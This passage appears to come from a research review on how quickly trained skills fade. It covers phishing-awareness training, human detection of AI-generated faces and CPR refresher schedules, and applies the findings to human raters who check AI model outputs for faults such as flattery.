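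The average hides differences between tricks. Before the course, students caught 66% of the emails whose links led to an unrelated web address. They caught all of them both right after the course and five months later. For addresses with a small misspelling, such as "vodafon.de" for "vodafone.de", they caught 46% before the course, 71% right after it and 42% five months later, so the entire gain was lost. A simple rule about where to look in an address is enough to spot an unrelated one, but spotting a misspelling requires attention to every letter. The percentages are rough because there were so few students. Still, a rater's overall score could easily hide the same problem if they keep catching obvious faults but lose the skill to catch subtle ones.

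Some of the students' small loss reflected a greater reluctance to flag messages as phishing rather than a loss of skill. Over the five months, their hit rate fell from 90% to 85%, but their false-alarm rate also fell, from 9% to 6%. The response-bias measure c rose from 0.02 to 0.25, a change that just missed statistical significance. Berens and colleagues interpret the positive value as excessive caution and suggest refreshers that reassure people. The hit and false-alarm rates they report imply the opposite, so a reassuring refresher would probably let more phishing through.

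### Whether the reminders worked

At six months, Reinheimer and colleagues gave each of four further groups a different reminder and tested them immediately. Three of the reminders covered the same content: an illustrated text, a video that told it as a story, and two sample emails with marked points that people had to explore. Most people spent between seven and ten minutes on these. The fourth was a shortened text that took about three minutes. Six months later, the researchers retested some of the same people, identified by a code. The table gives d′, with the number of people in brackets.

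| Reminder at 6 months | Straight after it | At 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 1.80 (35) | 1.77 (17) |
| Interactive examples | 1.73 (43) | 1.96 (12) |
| Illustrated text | 1.61 (31) | 1.93 (17) |
| Short text | 1.56 (32) | not tested |
| None | 1.46 (37) | 1.55 (36) |

The video and the interactive examples had the best immediate results, although the article assigns their two scores one way in the text and the opposite way in a table. Neither brought people back to the score of 2.13 measured after the tutorial. Reinheimer and colleagues report that the benefit of both lasted at least another six months. The office decided to send both to all staff twice a year.

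The case for those two formats is weaker than this suggests. According to the discussion, the illustrated text was no longer significantly better than the starting level at twelve months, but according to the results section it was (p = 0.009). More importantly, the researchers compared each reminder group with people who had never taken the tutorial. Employees who took the tutorial but got no reminder were also close to a significant improvement at twelve months (p = 0.060). The reminder groups scored 0.2 to 0.4 higher than these employees, but with 12 to 17 people in each group, the difference could easily be chance. Without the requirement to match each person's two tests, the scores are even closer, at 1.54 to 1.73 with a reminder and 1.55 without. A ten-minute reminder may well be worthwhile, but this study doesn't establish that it added much to what people would have remembered anyway.

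The timing of repeated training may also matter. *Phish me once, shame on you; phish me twice, shame on me*, a seminar abstract by Luo, describes an eight-month field study of more than 8,000 employees on three training schedules. Retention was best on an expanding schedule, in which the gaps between sessions grow longer. The abstract is only weak evidence, because it gives no figures and an error in its wording makes the third schedule unclear.

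### Unannounced emails

The largest of the recent live experiments found that training had almost no effect that could wear off. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed ten simulated phishing emails that UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system, sent to 19,789 employees over eight months. Every employee had to complete a security course of videos and quizzes once a year. Because their dates differed, some had just finished the course in any given month while others had finished it nearly a year before, so the researchers could measure how click rates changed with time since training.

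The odds of clicking hardly changed with time since the course. They were multiplied by 0.998 for each additional 30 days (95% confidence interval 0.996 to 1.000). If people were forgetting, that ratio should have been above 1. Employees who were overdue, with more than a year since their last course, did no worse than those who had finished within the past month. If the course's benefit had halved in four months, as the German tutorial's seems to have done, the odds of clicking should have risen visibly.

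There was no untrained group for comparison, so the flat line could mean that the course was useless, that its benefit lasts for more than a year, or that the benefit vanishes within days and the monthly averages hide it. A large lasting benefit seems unlikely, though, because 56% of employees clicked on at least one fake email in eight months. Ho and colleagues also cite the two German studies as evidence that people fall back to their starting level after four to five months, but neither study found this. Performance was still significantly above that level at four months in one and at five months in the other.

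The hospital also tested a second kind of training, this time with a comparison group. In *embedded training*, a person who clicks on a fake email immediately sees a page explaining the mistake. The hospital randomly assigned employees to see one of four such pages or a plain error message. Across all the emails, the groups with training pages clicked 1.7 percentage points less often. The effect was real, but the choice of email mattered far more. A fake notice about an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients, while one about vacation policy fooled 30.8%.

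The 1.7 points understate the pages' effect on people who saw them, because the average includes everyone who never clicked and so never received any training. But people who saw a page closed it at once in 37% to 51% of cases, depending on the version, and completed only 24% of sessions. Those who finished an interactive version had 19% lower odds of clicking again than those who left theirs unfinished, but they had chosen to finish it and may have been more careful to begin with.

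Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) found a more encouraging result in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*. During 2024 they sent more than 13,000 fake phishing emails to over 1,300 employees of 20 companies in one European group. Anyone who fell for an email had to complete a short course before resuming normal work. The emails' success rate fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter. They also report a 52% drop within six to eight months.

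This study had no untrained comparison group, so nobody knows how much of the drop the training caused. The emails changed from month to month, and the templates' success rates ranged from zero to 36%, so a run of emails that were easier to spot could look like learning. The lowest monthly rate, 2.8%, came in August, when much of the staff was on holiday. New employees, less than a tenth of the workforce, accounted for about a quarter of the successful attacks during hiring periods. This could mean that training helps, or that newcomers don't yet know what the company's real emails look like.

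Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of the people who fell for one email never fell for another, and credit the immediate feedback. But people fell for an average of 5.1% of the emails in the study, and at that rate someone who had learned nothing would still have a 62% chance of falling for none of the next nine. People who click once are probably more prone to it than average, so the feedback may have had some effect, but the 70% figure doesn't show how large it was. The study also doesn't measure how fast training wears off, because the training never stopped. Tóth and colleagues list that as a question for future research.

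### Teaching or reminding

*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a training page helps because of its lesson or because people learn that they failed, which could explain a benefit even if they close the page unread. The study sent three fake phishing emails over six weeks to 4,554 employees of a Swiss company. Some of those who entered a password on the fake website saw a training page. Others received an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. A control group received no message and so did not learn that it had failed. The table covers people who failed at least once.

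| Response to a failure | People | Failed two tests | Failed all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page at once | 151 | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Warning email | 136 | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Both | 143 | 13.3% | 0.7% |

The warning contained no advice on how to recognise phishing, yet it worked at least as well as the training page. People who received the warning also clicked on fewer links. Adding the training page to the warning made no significant difference. Lain and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from periodic reminders of the threat, and that alertness is what fades after training.

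Their interviews with 25 employees, 20 of whom had failed at least two tests, are consistent with this. Most had not read the training page. The few who had read it said they already knew the rules, and several blamed the number of emails they had to get through. One described the routine as "You just click: Next, next, next".

The experiment has three limitations. The warning was also a threat, so fear of compulsory training or of the manager's opinion may have caused part of its effect. The contrast in the last column is based on only about ten people in the control group and one or two in each of the others. Everyone at the company, including the control group, had also received training on joining and a refresher every year. Additional lessons may do little for people who already know the material, but a new rater may still need a first lesson on what sycophancy looks like.

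If alertness is what fades, the spacing of the tests could explain some of the conflict between experiments. An earlier experiment from Lain's group, *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), followed about 14,000 employees for 15 months and found that those offered voluntary training after a click later failed more often than those offered none. It used eight emails, nearly two months apart on average, while the later study spaced its emails a few weeks apart. Lain and colleagues suggest that any reminder effect had worn off before the next email arrived. They did not vary the spacing, so this explanation is untested.

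Repeat clicking also needs careful interpretation because some people are more likely to click than others. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 campaigns sent to 19,341 staff at an American university, in which everyone who clicked saw an educational page. Of those who clicked on one email, 20% clicked on the next, compared with 9% of those who had not. After adjusting for lasting differences between people, they estimated that the click and the page together caused between 1.4 and 7.1 points of this 11-point gap. Much of the rest reflects existing differences between those who clicked and those who did not. A developer that retrains only the raters who miss faults, and then compares them with everyone else, would likewise mix the effect of retraining with existing differences between raters.

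The remaining effect was stronger when the next email used similar persuasion, so explaining one trick did not reliably protect people from similar ones. Pages that marked the clues in the email slightly increased repeat clicking, while pages with an emotional message or a direct appeal to report suspicious mail largely eliminated it. Each campaign had its own email and page, so the effect of the page's design is hard to separate from that of the email. But the pattern agrees with the Swiss result that people were not missing a list of clues.

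### Knowing a cue and applying it

Reinheimer and colleagues call the German employees' test a best case. The instructions asked them to concentrate, half of the screenshots were phishing, and the mouse pointer already rested beside each dangerous link, with the real address on display. The hospital staff had to think of checking the address themselves while doing something else. Hydari and colleagues cite evidence that multitasking and a heavy memory load severely impair detection, which would affect the hospital staff much more than the German employees. Screenshot tests mainly measure whether people still know the cues, while live emails measure whether they use them when their attention is elsewhere.

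This probably accounts for much of the conflict, but the training also differed, and a tutorial of several hours with an instructor is hard to compare with a web page that people close within seconds. The measures differed too. A simulation records clicks on fake emails but not what people do with genuine ones, so it yields a failure rate but no d′, and a fall in clicks may only mean that people are ignoring more of their mail. None of these studies gave the same people both kinds of test over several months. Doing so would show how far people use what they know.

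Raters can be in either situation, depending on the task. A rater asked whether an answer flatters the user is doing something like the screenshot test, and may keep a useful part of their training for months. A rater scoring general helpfulness under time pressure has to notice the flattery unprompted, as the hospital staff had to notice a strange address. A rater could therefore pass a test on sycophancy but miss it in ordinary work, and only planted items in the work queue would reveal this. In that case, repeating the course would be the wrong remedy. A question about flattery on the rating form would prompt raters to look for it, and the Swiss results suggest that even a short reminder might help, though nobody in these studies tried either with raters.

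## Learning to spot AI-made faces

Checking whether a portrait is AI-made is in some ways closer to a rater's job than handling email is. The person knows they are looking for faults, and those faults come from an AI model that a newer one will soon replace. Experiments on these *deepfake* faces can therefore show both whether people forget a lesson and whether it still works on another model's output.

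### Five generators and two kinds of lesson

The longest follow-up is in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* by Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026). They first examined 100 faces from each of five image generators and listed the visible flaws, such as mismatched earrings or hair that merges with the skin. Three of the generators, StyleGAN2, StyleGAN3 and GRAM-HD, are generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older design in which one network makes faces while another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The other two are Stable Diffusion 3.5, from 2024, and the generator in GPT-5, from 2025.

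The flaws differed greatly between generators. Of the 18 types on the list, 13 appeared in StyleGAN2's faces and five in GPT-5's, but only two appeared in both. GPT-5's faces had no mismatched earrings or malformed teeth, and the main sign that they were AI-made was that they looked too perfect.

The researchers then assigned each of 524 participants to one generator and one of two lessons. The general lesson, a five-minute video with ten practice questions, covered flaws from all five generators. The specific lesson, a video of one to three minutes with five practice questions, covered only the generator the participant would be tested on. Before and after the lesson, participants judged ten single faces as real or fake and picked out the real face in ten pairs. The table shows their accuracy on single faces.

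| Generator | General lesson | Lesson on that generator |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 56.5% → 67.6% (+11.1) | 58.0% → 68.4% (+10.4) |
| StyleGAN3 | 65.3% → 72.0% (+6.7) | 65.1% → 79.2% (+14.1) |
| GRAM-HD | 72.8% → 77.3% (+4.5) | 70.0% → 83.3% (+13.3) |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 88.0% → 81.2% (−6.8) | 89.4% → 97.4% (+8.0) |
| GPT-5 | 75.1% → 75.7% (+0.6) | 82.0% → 93.9% (+11.9) |

The specific lesson was shorter but produced larger gains for every generator except StyleGAN2. The difference in gains was significant only for Stable Diffusion and GPT-5, the two newest generators. Untrained people also caught faces from these two most easily, probably because a polished look is easier to see at a glance than a flaw in skin texture. A new model can therefore make an existing lesson much less useful even when it doesn't make detection harder.

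The general lesson made participants in the Stable Diffusion group perform worse, because they mistook more real photographs for fakes. They already caught more than 90% of the fakes, and the lesson did not significantly change that. Half of the single faces were real, so if detection of fakes stayed the same, accuracy on real photographs must have fallen by about 14 points. The general lesson also lowered accuracy on real photographs in the StyleGAN3 and GPT-5 groups, but none of the specific lessons did so significantly.

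This is only indirect evidence about whether training goes out of date, because the general lesson included the flaws of Stable Diffusion and GPT-5. It shows that training works less well when it mixes useful cues with irrelevant ones. A direct test would teach people the flaws of StyleGAN2 and then show them faces from GPT-5, and the result might well be worse.

Advice based on one generator can be wrong for another. DISCERN-AI, a 15-to-20-minute lesson developed for StyleGAN2 faces, teaches people to disregard smooth skin, according to the University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026). That makes sense for StyleGAN2, because Guo and colleagues found no overly smooth skin in its faces. But they found it in more than half of Stable Diffusion's faces, so a person who remembered the advice perfectly would ignore one of the best clues in those faces.

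### The five-month retest

Five months later, 342 of the participants retook the test they had taken straight after the lesson, without seeing the training material again. Guo and colleagues compared the two scores for each combination of generator, lesson and task. Changes in average accuracy ranged from −7.3 to +6.4 points, and none of the 20 comparisons showed a significant decline. Guo and colleagues conclude that the training has lasting value.

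The groups were too small to support this conclusion firmly. The largest drop, from 76.3% to 69.0% accuracy, was among people who had taken the general lesson and judged pairs that included a StyleGAN2 face. The full group had scored 62.0% before the lesson, so if those who returned had started at the same level, they lost about half of their gain. Yet this drop was not statistically significant. With about 34 people in each group, and given how much scores varied, a drop would have to be roughly nine points to remain significant after correction for 20 comparisons, assuming a moderate correlation between each person's two scores. For GRAM-HD and StyleGAN3, the general lesson's entire gain on single faces was smaller than that.

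The largest rise is also poor evidence of retention. It came in the group that the general lesson had made worse at judging single faces from Stable Diffusion. Their accuracy rose from 79.8% to 86.2%, close to the 88.0% that the full group had scored before the lesson. They may have improved because they forgot part of the lesson and lost the extra suspicion it had caused, much as *Bad News* players seem to have regained their trust in real headlines.

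The study had no untrained group at any stage, so some of the improvement may have come from taking the test twice, and some of the accuracy at five months from seeing AI-made pictures elsewhere in the meantime. About a third of the participants did not return, and those who did may have been unusually capable or keen. The study paid bonuses of £5 or £10 to the top 30% in each group, which could have encouraged better performers to return. However, immediately after the lesson, the people who later returned had scored about two points above the full group in one of the two groups described above and about one point below it in the other.

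The retest also reused the earlier images. Participants may have recognised some faces and repeated their previous answers, which would make their skill look more stable than it was. Guo and colleagues added 20 new single faces from the same generator to check whether the skill carried over. Scores on these followed a similar pattern, so memory for particular faces is unlikely to explain the whole result.

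Results on the new faces don't show how much of the training gain lasted, because nobody had judged those faces before training or straight after it. The new faces might have been easier or harder than the old ones, so Guo and colleagues treat the results as descriptive. An untrained group judging the same 20 faces would have solved this problem. The trials also don't show how well people would do with faces from a newer generator.

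Even so, a general collapse in accuracy seems unlikely. The specific lessons had raised accuracy on single faces by 8 to 14 points, and no group in the study lost more than 7.3 points. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to how well they kept their accuracy. Among those who had taken a specific lesson, confidence fell from 3.67 to 3.41 on a five-point scale, though accuracy had not declined significantly.

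### Two weeks, with an untrained group

A better-controlled study found that the gains from training faded faster. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, compared five short lessons with no lesson, using pictures of everyday scenes and news events as well as portraits. The two most effective lessons were a written list of five tips on common errors in AI images, such as merged fingers and impossible reflections, and the same list with an example picture for each tip. Participants judged one set of 15 images straight afterwards and a different set two weeks later. Half of them saw the sets in the opposite order, so that a difference in difficulty between the sets would not be mistaken for forgetting.

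The main experiment included 1,112 people after exclusions, and a second, preregistered experiment included 561. The table gives the share of fakes the trained groups caught minus the share the untrained group caught.

| | Straight after | Two weeks later | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written tips, first experiment | 7.5 points | 4.5 points | 61% |
| Illustrated tips, first experiment | 13.0 points | 4.9 points | 38% |
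| Written tips, second experiment | 11.3 points | 6.9 points | 61% |
| Illustrated tips, second experiment | 12.6 points | 8.6 points | 68% |

Of the four leads at two weeks, only that of the illustrated tips in the second experiment was statistically significant. Geissler and colleagues say the effects in the main experiment did not persist, but the estimates suggest that people kept roughly half of the benefit, with wide margins of error.

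In the first experiment, people who read written tips caught 68.8% of fakes immediately and 68.1% two weeks later. The untrained group went from 61.3% to 63.5% over the same period, so the tip readers' lead shrank by two-fifths even though their own score barely changed. The untrained group's improvement was not significant and may have been chance. But the five-month study had no untrained group, so a similar change over those five months could easily hide a real loss of the training's benefit.

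The lesson by Guo and colleagues may also have been better than the tips. It dealt only with faces, and its practice questions explained each answer, whereas people given the tips only read them. But in the experiments by Geissler and colleagues, ten rounds of practice at judging images, with immediate feedback but no explanation of what to look for, produced no gain straight afterwards.

DISCERN-AI is the only other lesson of this kind that researchers appear to have tested after a delay. It combines instructions on which features to trust with practice on examples. *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* (Seabrooke, Pattni and colleagues, 2024) reports four experiments with a total of 661 people. Without training, people did worse than chance because they found StyleGAN2's faces more convincing than real ones. In two experiments, people did either a shortened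 version of the lesson or an unrelated control task, then took one test immediately and another 20 days later. Those who had taken the lesson still scored above chance on the second test, which participants were not expecting, according to the University of Southampton.

The lesson's effect therefore lasted nearly three weeks, but someone could lose much of a large gain and still score above chance. The test straight after the lesson may also have helped the effect last, as an immediate test did in the inoculation experiments by Capewell and colleagues.

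### Better eyes or more suspicion?

Many other studies tested people only in the same session as the training, so they measured the immediate effect of training but not how quickly it wore off. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, gave people about five minutes of training and tested them immediately on StyleGAN3 faces. The training pointed out flaws, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth, and then gave participants ten practice faces with feedback. Some participants were *super-recognizers*, people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, and others were ordinary members of an online panel. Separate groups took the test with and without training.

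| | Fakes caught | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super-recognizers, untrained | 41% | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Super-recognizers, trained | 64% | 0.74 | −0.02 |
| Ordinary participants, untrained | 31% | −0.49 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary participants, trained | 51% | −0.07 | 0.00 |

Training helped both ordinary participants and super-recognizers tell AI-made faces from real ones, and their gains did not differ significantly. But ordinary participants improved only from below chance to about chance, while super-recognizers ended well above it. At least for this task, choosing skilled people mattered as much as training them.

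The detection rates overstate the improvement in skill. Untrained people were reluctant to call a face fake, and training removed that reluctance. A signal detection calculation using average sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c) suggests that this shift accounts for about 60% of the rise in fakes caught among ordinary participants and about half among super-recognizers. Other participants had to pick the fake from a pair, so reluctance to call a face fake was largely irrelevant. In that task, training raised accuracy by only six percentage points among ordinary participants and ten among super-recognizers.

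Trained people also took much longer over each face. Ordinary participants' typical response time rose from 1.6 to 3.0 seconds, and super-recognizers' from 2.2 to 4.3. If people go back to quick glances after a few weeks, they could miss flaws even though they still remember what to look for. That would resemble the loss of alertness that Lain and colleagues suspect in phishing training. Gray and colleagues did not test whether the benefit lasts, and they call a follow-up an important next step.

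Repeating a lesson can also make people too suspicious. In *A Study of Training Strategies on Enhancing Human Detection of AI-Synthesized Faces* (Chen, Seo and colleagues, 2025), 237 people took two training sessions, with a test before, between and after them. The second session tended to lower accuracy on real faces for people who saw only examples of flaws in fake faces, but not for people whose training also included real faces. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, a study of 184 people, a short lesson made people better at judging synthetic faces but worse at judging real ones. A booster session for raters should probably include sound answers as well as faulty ones. Otherwise, it may restore the rate at which raters catch faulty answers mainly by making them flag more answers overall, including sound ones.

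### Are visible flaws easier to remember?

The five-month result looks better than most inoculation results, which often faded within weeks, possibly because a visible flaw is more concrete than a rhetorical technique. A person who has learned to compare earrings knows where to look and can usually answer yes or no, and seeing earrings may remind them of the lesson. Someone who has learned about flattery has to judge how much praise is too much, without a clear cutoff.

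The evidence for this hypothesis is mixed. Students trained to spot phishing kept the simple rule about unrelated web addresses for five months but lost their gain on small misspellings, which demand closer attention. By contrast, the tips that Geissler and colleagues tested described concrete visual errors, yet lost about half their benefit within two weeks. Adding example pictures did not clearly make the benefit last longer. The phishing students had also practised with explanations and taken a test immediately, so practice could explain their retention just as well as the type of cue. No study seems to have taught people visual flaws and rhetorical techniques with equal practice and then tested both after the same delays.

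Results for text would be more relevant to raters, but they are scarce. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. Explicit feedback helped to correct participants' initial mistaken ideas about how AI writes, such as that its style is rigid, and made participants better at judging how reliable their own answers were. No published study appears to have retested people weeks or months after such training.

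Even if concrete cues do last longer in memory, they may stop being useful sooner. Mismatched earrings are easy to remember, but they did not help with GPT-5. In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) taught people to use overall impressions instead, such as how symmetrical, attractive or memorable a face is. These might carry over better to new generators, but the team has yet to establish this and is still working on making the benefits last, according to the Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026).

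## Resuscitation training: trials that vary the refresher interval

The studies of headlines, phishing emails and faces don't show how often people need a refresher, because most of them gave everyone a refresher at the same point or gave none. Researchers have studied this question in cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the chest compressions and rescue breaths that keep a person alive after their heart stops. They randomly assigned people to different refresher intervals and tested them up to a year later.

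Many nurses rarely perform CPR at work, so they get little practice between courses, much like a rater who seldom sees a manipulative answer. A CPR certificate doesn't guarantee the skill. Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues (2020), in *Training interval in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, tested American nursing students who were all certified. Their average scores were between 55 and 62 out of 100 for compressions, where the pass mark was 75, and between 16 and 23 for rescue breaths.

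### Practice every 1, 3, 6 or 12 months

In *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills* (2019), Anderson, Sebaldt and colleagues randomly assigned nurses to practise every one, three, six or 12 months. In each session, the nurses did two minutes of CPR on a manikin, with visual feedback and coaching, and had up to three attempts to reach a standard called "Excellent CPR". For this, at least 90% of their compressions had to have a depth of 50 to 60 millimetres, a rate of 100 to 120 a minute and a full release of the chest. All the groups took a test after 12 months.

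The group sizes below come from a 2020 review by Yeung, Djarv and colleagues, *Spaced Versus Massed Learning in Resuscitation Training (EIT #1601)*. They wrote it for the International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation (ILCOR), which assesses research for resuscitation bodies.

| Practice | Nurses analysed | Reached the standard | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every month | 26 | 15 | 58% |
| Every 3 months | 46 | 12 | 26% |
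| Every 6 months | 47 | 10 | 21% |
| Every 12 months | 48 | 7 | 15% |

The monthly group did significantly better than each of the others. Among the other three, even the gap between 26% and 15% could easily be chance, so the trial doesn't establish that practising every three months is better than practising once a year. The standard was strict enough that a nurse who got the depth right in 85% of compressions failed, so the 15% in the last row doesn't mean that the rest of that group had forgotten how to do CPR.

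Dropout is a bigger problem. Yeung and colleagues note that the monthly group lost the most people, which is why only 26 nurses remained in it. Veeva's *Optimal training frequency for attainment and maintenance of high quality CPR*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists 244 participants. If that many nurses started, in four equal groups of 61, the monthly group lost about 57% of its members and the others lost between 21% and 25%. These figures are rough because the 244 may have been only a target.

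On the same assumption, about 25% of the nurses assigned to monthly practice both stayed and reached the standard, compared with 20%, 16% and 11% in the other groups. This removes most of the monthly group's lead over the three-month group. The comparison is strict, since some of the nurses who left could probably have passed, but those who came back every month for a year may already have been more motivated. An employer that holds the sessions during paid hours might lose fewer people.

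The trial also compares whole schedules, so the gap between sessions wasn't the only difference. The monthly group practised far more often and had its last session much closer to the final test. Which of these helped may not matter to a manager choosing a schedule, but the results can't be read as a forgetting curve, because nobody knows how much of the difference came from extra practice.

### Other trials of short, frequent practice

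A second trial gave very similar results. Yeung and colleagues report that 25 of 46 people who had practised regularly reached the excellent standard after a year, compared with 6 of 41 in the control group. *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills* (Silva, Couto and colleagues, 2025) describes the practice as monthly and the control group's training as annual. The two trials shared two authors, so they aren't fully independent. In an older trial, *Effects of monthly practice on nursing students' CPR psychomotor skill performance*, students who practised for only six minutes a month maintained or improved their skills over a year. Students who didn't practise gave shallower compressions at month 12 than at month 9.

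Sullivan and colleagues found that longer gaps did better in a trial that Yeung and colleagues also review. They gave nurses 15-minute sessions every two, three or six months, or only the standard course, and timed how quickly the nurses acted in a simulated cardiac arrest.

| Training | Median time to first compression | Median time to defibrillation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard course only | 33 seconds | 157 seconds |
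| Every 6 months | 21 seconds | 138 seconds |
| Every 3 months | 14 seconds | 115 seconds |
| Every 2 months | 13 seconds | 109 seconds |

In this trial, sessions every three months worked nearly as well as sessions every two months. The result may differ from Anderson's because the two trials used different measures. People probably remember what to do first for longer than they retain the skill of pressing to within a centimetre of the right depth. Students in the phishing study by Berens and colleagues likewise retained a simple rule better than a fine distinction.

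Silva and colleagues found no difference between practice every three months and every six, and suggest that six may be enough. But their trial was unlikely to detect a difference, because only 43 medical students completed it and both groups had a median final score of 98%, which left almost no room for one group to do better. The students also took the final test with the manikin's live feedback switched on. At their first attempts, before the trial split them into groups, their median score was 60% without feedback and 95% with it. The final test therefore measured how well students could follow the feedback display, which can make up for a good deal of forgetting.

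### The spacing effect

Skills usually last longer when the same amount of practice is spread over several sessions instead of one. Psychologists call this the *spacing effect*. It extends beyond physical skills. *A Meta-analytic Review of the Effectiveness of Spacing and Retrieval Practice* (Murray, Horner and Göbel, 2025) found a small to medium benefit in mathematics.

Cepeda and colleagues reported in 2008 that the best gap between sessions grows with how long the learning has to last. Waldolf, Dion and colleagues (2023), in *The timing of booster sessions may not improve resuscitation skill retention*, give a rule of thumb from research outside medicine that the booster should come 10% to 30% of the way between the first session and the final test.

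Suppose someone takes a course today and will need the skill in 180 days. Ten per cent of 180 is 18 and thirty per cent is 54, so the booster should fall between day 18 and day 54. The answer changes a little if the percentages refer to the time between the booster and the test. For a booster on day g and a proportion p,

g = p(180 − g), so g = 180p/(1 + p),

which gives day 16 to day 42. A booster after about a month fits both versions. For a test after 29 days, the first version gives day 3 to day 9, close to when the inoculation researchers held their boosters.

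The rule is based on one booster and one date when performance matters. Raters need their skill every working day, and a gap that is ideal for a test in six months may allow their accuracy to fall before then.

Waldolf and colleagues tested the rule on hospital staff. They offered a ten-minute booster to some staff three weeks after a CPR course, to others after eight weeks, and to a third group not at all, then retested everyone four months after the course. They describe both booster dates as within the recommended range, but eight weeks is nearly half the time between the course and the retest. Average retest scores were 10.2 out of 13 without a booster, 9.8 with the early one and 9.5 with the late one, and the differences were not significant.

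This is weak evidence against boosters. The group without one had scored 9.7 right after the course, so on this measure it had lost nothing that a booster could restore. Waldolf and colleagues suggest that taking the test after the course served as practice, as it seems to have done in the inoculation experiments. Only 73 people finished the trial, 16 of them in the late group.

### Cramming first, then spreading out

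In their 2020 trial, Oermann and colleagues gave every student four sessions, spaced one day, one week, one month or three months apart, so the amount of practice was the same for every gap. Before practising in the fourth session, students averaged 90, 88, 83 and 81 for compressions, from the shortest gap to the longest, and 88, 85, 78 and 68 for rescue breaths. Students with shorter gaps scored higher, but they had also had less time to forget since their last session.

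*Personalized Training Schedules for Retention and Sustainment of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Skills* (Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues, 2022) reports the follow-up. The students with short gaps between their first sessions had lost their early lead by the next session, up to six months later. According to the abstract, students with longer initial gaps performed better at three or six months, but the results show no significant difference. There was none after a year of refreshers either. The trial therefore doesn't demonstrate a lasting benefit from spreading out the first few sessions, but it suggests that people can finish their initial training within days or weeks without doing worse later, provided they get refreshers.

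The interval between refreshers made more difference. After a year, students who refreshed every three months did better than those who refreshed every six, with an effect size of 0.36 for compressions and 0.53 for rescue breaths. A third group had no fixed interval. Instead, software from the US Air Force Research Laboratory used each student's past scores to predict when their compressions would fall below the pass mark, and scheduled the next session for that date, with at least a week and at most six months between sessions.

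These students did as well as the three-month group with an average of 3.3 sessions instead of four. Their compression scores also varied less, so fewer people were far below the average. About half needed only two sessions in the year, while 14% needed five or more, so a fixed interval would have given some students too many sessions and others too few.

The results warrant some caution. Only 225 of the 475 students who started finished the year, mostly because the others had graduated. Laerdal, which makes the manikins, funded the study, and some of the authors worked at the laboratory that developed the software.

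### What resuscitation bodies recommend

The American Heart Association's *Part 12* (2025), the education chapter of its CPR guidelines, recommends booster sessions for people who learned CPR in a single course. It also says that spreading the course itself over several sessions is reasonable. The trials behind the booster recommendation mostly used intervals of one to six months, but the recommendation doesn't specify one. According to the chapter, attendance fell as sessions became more frequent. Resuscitation Council UK's *Education Guidelines* also recommend spaced learning, along with devices that give feedback during compressions.

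The evidence is weaker than this agreement suggests. ILCOR's *Education Implementation and Teams* (2026) keeps spaced learning as a weak recommendation based on very low-certainty evidence, after an updated search found only two new studies, both small. *What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies*, a review of retraining in CPR for children, found that two minutes of practice a month appeared to help, but that the studies did not agree on the best interval.

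*Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education* (Lee, 2026) reviewed 20 studies and found that spaced training was generally associated with better retention. However, it omits Anderson's trial and credits the 2020 trial by Oermann and colleagues with showing better retention at three months, although that trial's article states that retention was not its focus.

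All 17 studies in the review by Yeung and colleagues tested practical skills on manikins, and none measured the quality of CPR on real patients. The closest evidence is an observational study of newborn care, in which deaths within 24 hours fell from 11.1 to 7.2 per 1,000 births after staff began practising for three to five minutes a week. Other changes at the hospital could have contributed, since the study did not randomly assign anyone to the practice. The phishing research has the same gap between what people can do in a test and what they do at work.

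### Which skills fade fastest

Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies, examine how skills beyond CPR decline without practice. In the larger one, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), Tatel and Ackerman collected 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports on skills with a physical component. Without practice, accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month. Speed, and measures that combined speed with accuracy, fell by 0.06.

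| Measure of performance | Time until half of the training gain was lost |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | about 6.5 months |
| Speed and accuracy mixed | about 11 months |
| Speed | about 13 months |

These are averages over very different tasks, and a constant monthly loss would miss a steep drop in the first days, like the one Ebbinghaus found, so they are more useful for estimating loss over months than over weeks. Tatel and Ackerman also warn that taking a retention test can help people relearn a skill, which makes the loss look smaller.

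A smaller meta-analysis from 1998 combined 189 results from 53 articles and found essentially no loss of skill immediately after training (d = −0.01) but a very large loss after more than a year without practice (d = −1.4). Skill declined more on cognitive tasks than on physical ones, and more on tasks that demanded accuracy than on those that demanded speed. Judging text is cognitive and depends on accuracy, so raters who stop using a skill may lose it sooner than Tatel and Ackerman's figures suggest. A developer that tracked only how many outputs raters judged per hour could easily miss the loss, because speed tends to last longer than accuracy.

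Both analyses concern skills that people had stopped using, whereas raters judge text all day. The job may give raters enough practice at spotting common faults, at least if someone tells them when they are wrong. But a rater can go for weeks without seeing a rare fault, such as severe manipulation, so the figures for disuse are more relevant to those faults.

### A manikin and a text

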